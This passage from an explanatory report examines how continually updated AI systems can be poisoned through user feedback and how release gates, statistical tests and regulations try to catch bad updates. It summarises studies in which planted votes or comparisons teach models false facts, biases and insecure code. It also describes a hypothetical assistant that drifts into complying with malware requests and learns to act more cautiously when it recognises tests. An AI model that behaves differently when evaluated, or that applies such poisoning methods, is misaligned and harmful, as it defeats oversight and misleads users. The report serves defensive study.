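Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether an ordinary user could plant false statements in a language model this way. Their simulated attacker could write prompts and vote the model's answers up or down, but could not write the answers or alter the training data directly. The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker rated a tenth of them, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback.

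They first measured how much this kind of training could change a model if the attacker had privileged access and put false statements straight into the training data. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of two-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. These figures are an upper limit, and ordinary users achieved much less:

| What the attacker promoted | Type of question | Before | After |
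|---|---|---|---|
| False facts about invented creatures | Two choices | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts |
| False financial news | Two choices | 34% | 81% |
| Insecure code | Two choices | – | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended | – | 60% |

Picking at random between two choices would give 50%, so the 51% result means that the model stopped rejecting the false claim, not that it came to believe it. The 65% and 81% results are stronger evidence that it learned to prefer the falsehood.

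When the model answered in its own words, votes hardly affected its claims about invented creatures or financial news. Even with 10,000 rated answers, half of them from the attacker, only 16% of its open-ended answers contained the falsehood. Insecure code was easier to promote, probably because the model could already write it and training only had to make it more likely. This is the more worrying result for coding assistants, because the flaw was a single setting that disables a security check, and the code still runs.

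A general test would not have revealed any of these changes. Scores on a short version of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed about the same after the attacks.

Adding honest feedback gave surprisingly little protection. With 100 of the attacker's examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary feedback didn't counteract the attack because it was about unrelated subjects. A smaller share means a smaller shift in the φb formula, where the share that matters is the attacker's share of feedback on the same subject. The attacker supplied 1% of all the feedback but probably nearly all of it on this subject.

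The training method also matters. The main results come from KTO, which learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the attack reached only 11% on two-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. These numbers are far lower than the KTO results, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable.

An attacker who can supply the answers as well as the votes has a much easier task. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao et al., 2024) added comparisons that favoured positive or negative mentions of a target, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, to two public datasets. When these made up 1% of the larger dataset, a reward model trained on it preferred the planted answers 90% of the time over the answers people had originally favoured, up from 65%. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons didn't change.

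Repeated training then amplified the effect. In each round, a language model wrote 32 answers to every prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the language model learned from the chosen answers. One round was enough to double the frequency of the planted opinions in most experiments, and further rounds generally raised it more. A loop like this can keep strengthening a bias without any new false feedback, whereas a running average stops moving once it has shifted by φb. Baumgärtner and colleagues found the planted examples hard to detect because they closely resembled ordinary ones. Using separate data to train the reward model and the language model reduced the effect.

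Both studies used small models in simulated pipelines and weighted the attacker's feedback the same as everyone else's. A company may limit how many votes it accepts from one account, or discard votes on strange prompts. Hillel and colleagues could not evaluate such safeguards, so nobody outside the companies knows how many hostile votes would reach training. A company could find out by having staff vote for a harmless invented fact from ordinary accounts, then checking whether an unreleased copy of the next version repeats it.

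## Deciding which updates to release

The last premise of the argument for frequent updating is that the makers catch bad updates in time, before they do serious harm or become too hard to undo. To do this they need a release gate, meaning the tests and decisions an update must pass before users receive it. A thorough gate has five stages:

1. Offline tests. The team runs the new version on stored tasks, including tests of safety and of old skills, and compares it with both the live version and the frozen model.
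2. A shadow run. The new version receives the same live requests as the current one, but users never see its answers.
3. A limited release. A random 1% of users, say, get the new version, and the team compares their outcomes with everyone else's.
4. Full release. The team keeps monitoring, and ideally leaves a small random group on the old version for comparison.
5. Rollback. If something goes wrong, the team restores a saved copy of the earlier weights, instructions and memory.

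A shadow run is an almost complete test of a rain forecaster, because the weather doesn't depend on who sees the forecast. It is a much weaker test of a coding assistant, because users can't accept or reject suggestions they never see. A limited release records those responses but can miss rare faults. If the 1% of users in the release hold 1,000 conversations a day and a fault affects one in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear on the first day. After full release, it would appear about 100 times a day.

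Detecting a fault isn't enough if nobody acts on it, as when OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite its staff's doubts.

### What it takes to pass

Suppose the old and new versions attempt the same 1,000 tasks and get different results on about 100 of them. The difference in their success rates has a standard error of about one percentage point (√100/1,000). The table shows how often an update would pass under three rules, each using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

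| Rule for release | 2 points worse | 1 point worse | No change | 1 point better | 2 points better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No significant drop | 36% | 74% | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| A drop of 2 points ruled out | 5% | 26% | 64% | 91% | 99% |
| Significant improvement | Under 1% | Under 1% | 5% | 26% | 64% |

Under the first rule, a smaller test lets more harmful updates through, because noise hides real drops. Cursor's check sounds like this rule, since it blocks a version of Composer if something has got significantly worse. The third rule requires evidence that the update is better, but it also rejects most small improvements, which are mainly what frequent updating produces.

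### False approvals over many updates

Even the strictest of these rules approves 5% of updates that make the system no better. Over 20 such updates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A team that updates every five hours tests about 144 versions a month, and if none of them made the system better, about seven would still pass.

More realistically, suppose a tenth of the 144 updates are real improvements and the gate passes 80% of those. It then passes about 11 or 12 good updates and six or seven useless ones, so more than a third of the released updates don't improve the score. These useless updates can still do harm, because each may change behaviour that the tests don't measure.

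The team could keep the chance of any false approval in a month below 5% by tightening each test to a significance level of 0.035%. But each test would then need almost three times as many cases to detect the same share of real improvements, and a team on a five-hour schedule has little time to collect them.

Losses can also build up even when every test result is correct. If the gate allows each version to be 1% worse than the last, 20 updates can leave the system with 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of its original performance. Applying the same 1% margin to a comparison with the original frozen model limits the total loss to 1%, apart from testing errors. This is another way to limit Type I regret.

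### Bio-creep

Drug regulators already knew about this kind of decline. A company can often win approval by showing that its drug is not much worse than an existing one. If the existing drug won approval the same way, each generation of drugs can be slightly worse than the last, a decline researchers call bio-creep.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same problem for medical AI in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients a model flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five points and at least one rose.

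A developer can satisfy that rule at every step and still make the model worse. If one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25, both measures end up 1.25 points lower. In the first simulation, the developer kept proposing updates like these. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. In a third, every proposal was four points better than the version in use.

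Feng and colleagues compared six policies. One approved nothing, and another approved everything. A third tested each proposal against only the latest approved version, and a fourth against only the original. The remaining two required a proposal to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and also limited errors over time. The table omits one of these two, which performed almost identically to the other. All figures are sensitivities.

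| Policy | Declining proposals, final version | Alternating proposals, final version | Improving proposals, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve nothing | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | Useless | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

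Comparing only with the latest version allowed a seven-point decline in the first simulation. Comparing only with the original prevented that decline but lost later gains, because once the model had improved on its starting sensitivity of about 70%, almost any proposal still looked acceptable next to the original. The policy approved about 42 updates, many of them harmful. Comparing with every approved version avoided both problems, but it was slower to approve real improvements, as the last column shows.

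The policy in the bottom row has an error budget that allows an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 time points. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. An unlimited window would offer a stronger guarantee, but the budget would eventually run out and the policy would stop approving anything.

A guarantee of 0.2 bad approvals per 15-update window allows about one every six years if the model is updated monthly. If the model is updated every five hours, the window lasts about three days, and the same guarantee allows about two bad approvals a month.

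The guarantee also requires the ranking of the versions to stay fairly constant. Feng and colleagues simulated a world in which each proposal was worse on average than the version in use but looked better at certain times. The policy that compares each proposal with all approved versions averaged a sensitivity of 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for approving nothing. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) makes the same criticism of earlier controls on bio-creep, which work only if the data distribution stays the same. The sixth premise is therefore weakest when conditions are changing.

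Feng and colleagues doubt that a fully automatic policy can both limit errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### Why a test set wears out

A team that uses the same 1,000 tasks for every gate will gradually select versions that happen to suit those tasks. Suppose it tests 20 versions, none of them really better than the current one. With a standard error of one point, the best of the 20 will look about 1.9 points better, which is enough to pass the strictest rule. The best of 144 will look about 2.6 points better. Neither would show an improvement on a new set of tasks. Choosing versions by score causes this even if nobody trains on the test answers.

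The most reliable remedy is to test updates on fresh cases. Feng and colleagues test proposals only on data collected after the developer has submitted them. But at FutureWorld's rate of 320 usable outcomes a day, collecting 1,000 fresh outcomes takes about three days, and a team that updates daily would have several new versions waiting to be tested by then.

Another approach is to limit how much each test reveals, for example by adding a little noise to the reported scores. Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable test set of this kind in 2015. Feng and colleagues point out that such methods can't evaluate an update that relies on a new kind of measurement, such as an additional blood test, because the old test set doesn't contain that measurement.

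### Stopping a test early

During a limited release, the team will want to check the results every day and stop as soon as they are clear, but with an ordinary significance test this raises the false positive rate. If there is no real difference between two versions and the team checks ten times at the 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 19%. With unlimited checks, it approaches 100%.

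A group sequential test, which Feng and colleagues use, controls the overall error rate across a planned number of checks by making each check stricter. For ten equally spaced checks, testing each at a significance level of about 1% keeps the overall error rate at 5%.

An anytime-valid test allows any number of checks, with no plan at all. One way to build one is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on the new version whenever the two versions get different results on a task:

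- The gambler stakes 20% of the current money each time, so the total is multiplied by 1.2 if the new version did better and by 0.8 if the old one did.
- If neither version is better, these are fair bets and the gambler's average wealth stays at $1, whatever the stopping rule.
- The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most one in 20. If more than one in 20 such gamblers got there and stopped, their average wealth would be above $1.

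The team can therefore approve the update as soon as the total reaches $20, and the chance of approving a useless one is at most 5%. If the new version does better on 60% of the tasks where the results differ, this takes about 150 such tasks. If it does better on only 55%, the total tends not to grow with stakes of 20%, but with stakes of 10% it would reach $20 after about 600 such tasks. A badly chosen stake means the team needs more data, but it doesn't raise the chance of approving a useless update above 5%.

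The same method can trigger a rollback. A second gambler bets that the new version is worse, and the team restores the old one if that gambler reaches $20. The team can check after every user, and the chance of a false alarm stays below 5% however long the release lasts. But that limit applies to each update separately, so over 144 useless updates the team could expect up to seven false approvals.

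### When an evaluation lapses

So far the gate has tested whether one version should replace another. Outside evaluators, such as government AI safety institutes, have a different problem, because the system they tested may not be the one people use a month later. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) sets out the argument:

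1. Evaluators test a fixed model and report on what it can do and what it refuses to do.
2. The report applies to the deployed system only as long as that system is the model they tested.
3. A model that learns in use changes with its users' feedback.
4. After enough learning, the report therefore describes a model that no longer exists.

It illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. Users who object to a refusal often have legitimate reasons, so the assistant learns that giving in usually pleases them. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, though nobody has attacked it. The assistant may also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them. Testing it continuously could make this worse, because it would also learn from the tests.

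A developer can learn from users without changing a model's weights while they are using it. The team can collect feedback, train a new version, freeze it, test it and release it, as Cursor does with Composer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes ordinary model releases in this way, and accepts that an evaluation stays valid until the next release. With frozen checkpoints, evaluators have a fixed model to test, so the third step of the argument fails.

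Checkpoints solve the problem only if testing keeps up with releases. If a full safety evaluation takes two weeks and the team releases a version every five hours, it will release about 67 versions before the evaluation is finished. It is more practical to test each version briefly and run the full evaluation less often. The team then has to decide when the last full evaluation is too old to rely on.

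The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds, which would require a new evaluation once a model has moved a set distance from the version that evaluators tested. In the earlier example of unscored drift, each update moved a model's refusal rate by 0.2 percentage points. With a bound of two points, random drift would typically trigger a new evaluation after about 100 updates, or three weeks if there is an update every five hours. Drift in a constant direction would trigger one after ten updates, or about two days. The bound works only for behaviours that someone measures. The initiative also suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model learned and checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still present, but it says the tools for such checks don't exist yet.

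Its argument is about weights, and it treats memory as a smaller problem because people can delete a stored document. Experiments by Shao and colleagues suggest otherwise, since their coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests once it used its own notes. A checkpoint should therefore include the agent's notes as well as its weights. If every customer's agent keeps its own notes, evaluators can test only a sample of the agents.

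### Rules for planned changes

Regulators have started to approve plans for changing a system instead of every individual change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) historically approved only "locked" medical algorithms, which couldn't change after approval. It now also accepts predetermined change control plans. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), the agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain:

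- a description of the planned changes;
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan when the maker first applies to sell the device. After that, the maker can make the changes the plan describes without a new application for each one.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools and many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a system complies with the Act. For systems that keep learning after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. This covers systems "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", as described in the Commission's *Recital 128* page.

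The Act also addresses two dangers described earlier. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. It also calls for measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

As of December 2026, the duties in Article 15 do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. The regulation kept the rule on planned changes and did not name Article 43 in the postponement, but it postponed the requirements that a conformity assessment checks.

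The transition rules could discourage updating, because a company could avoid the new duties for longer by leaving an old system unchanged. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

It is also unclear which updates count as substantial. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a hiring tool that a company regularly retrains on the past year's applications. The kind of data stays the same, but the tool's accuracy may shift between demographic groups. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on such cases. Until it issues them, whether an update counts as substantial depends largely on how broadly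 the provider described its planned changes at the first assessment. Article 43 of the Act doesn't limit how many changes a plan may cover, so a plan that compares each version only with the previous one could allow bio-creep, in which small losses in performance add up over successive updates.

An update can also comply with its plan and still cause harm elsewhere. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses those scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the scores no longer mean what they did when the alarm system's maker tested it, so the alarm system may miss patients who are deteriorating. The update would pass a gate that tests only the first system, so the hospital would have to test the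 two together to catch the problem.

### Locked, scheduled and continuous updates

The update schedule determines how much evidence is available for each release decision. The table assumes 320 usable outcomes a day and versions that differ on a tenth of cases, as in the earlier example. Each test uses only outcomes that have arrived since the previous update and has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of the size shown.

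| Schedule | Smallest drop in success rate the gate can catch | Useless updates approved per year, at 5% | Later updates lost if the team rolls back after three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | – | 0 | – |
| Monthly | 0.8 points | At most 0.6 | 0 |
| Daily | 4.4 points | At most 18 | About 3 |
| Every five hours | About 10 points | At most 88 | About 14 |

A locked system isn't updated, so there are no bad updates to catch. Monitoring can still show that the system is becoming outdated, but the team can't correct that without unlocking it. With monthly updates, the gate can detect fairly small declines before release, and the previous version is usually recent enough to restore without much loss. For a system with far more outcomes, such as Cursor Tab, the gate could detect much smaller declines on any of these schedules, provided that feedback arrives before the next update.

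Rolling back a bad update is harder when a system is updated continuously, because the team must either lose the later updates or redo them by retraining from an earlier version. That retraining may use feedback from conversations that the bad update had already influenced.

A team that updates every five hours can recover some of the lost precision by testing updates in groups. Over a month it collects as many outcomes as a team that updates monthly, so it can detect a 0.8-point gap between its current version and a saved copy from the start of the month. That comparison doesn't identify which of the 144 updates caused the gap. If the team has kept every version and can replay the month's cases, it can find an abrupt fault in about eight comparisons by testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the drop, and so on. Noise may still hide a small fault, and if a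 slow decline is spread across all 144 updates, removing a single update won't reverse it.
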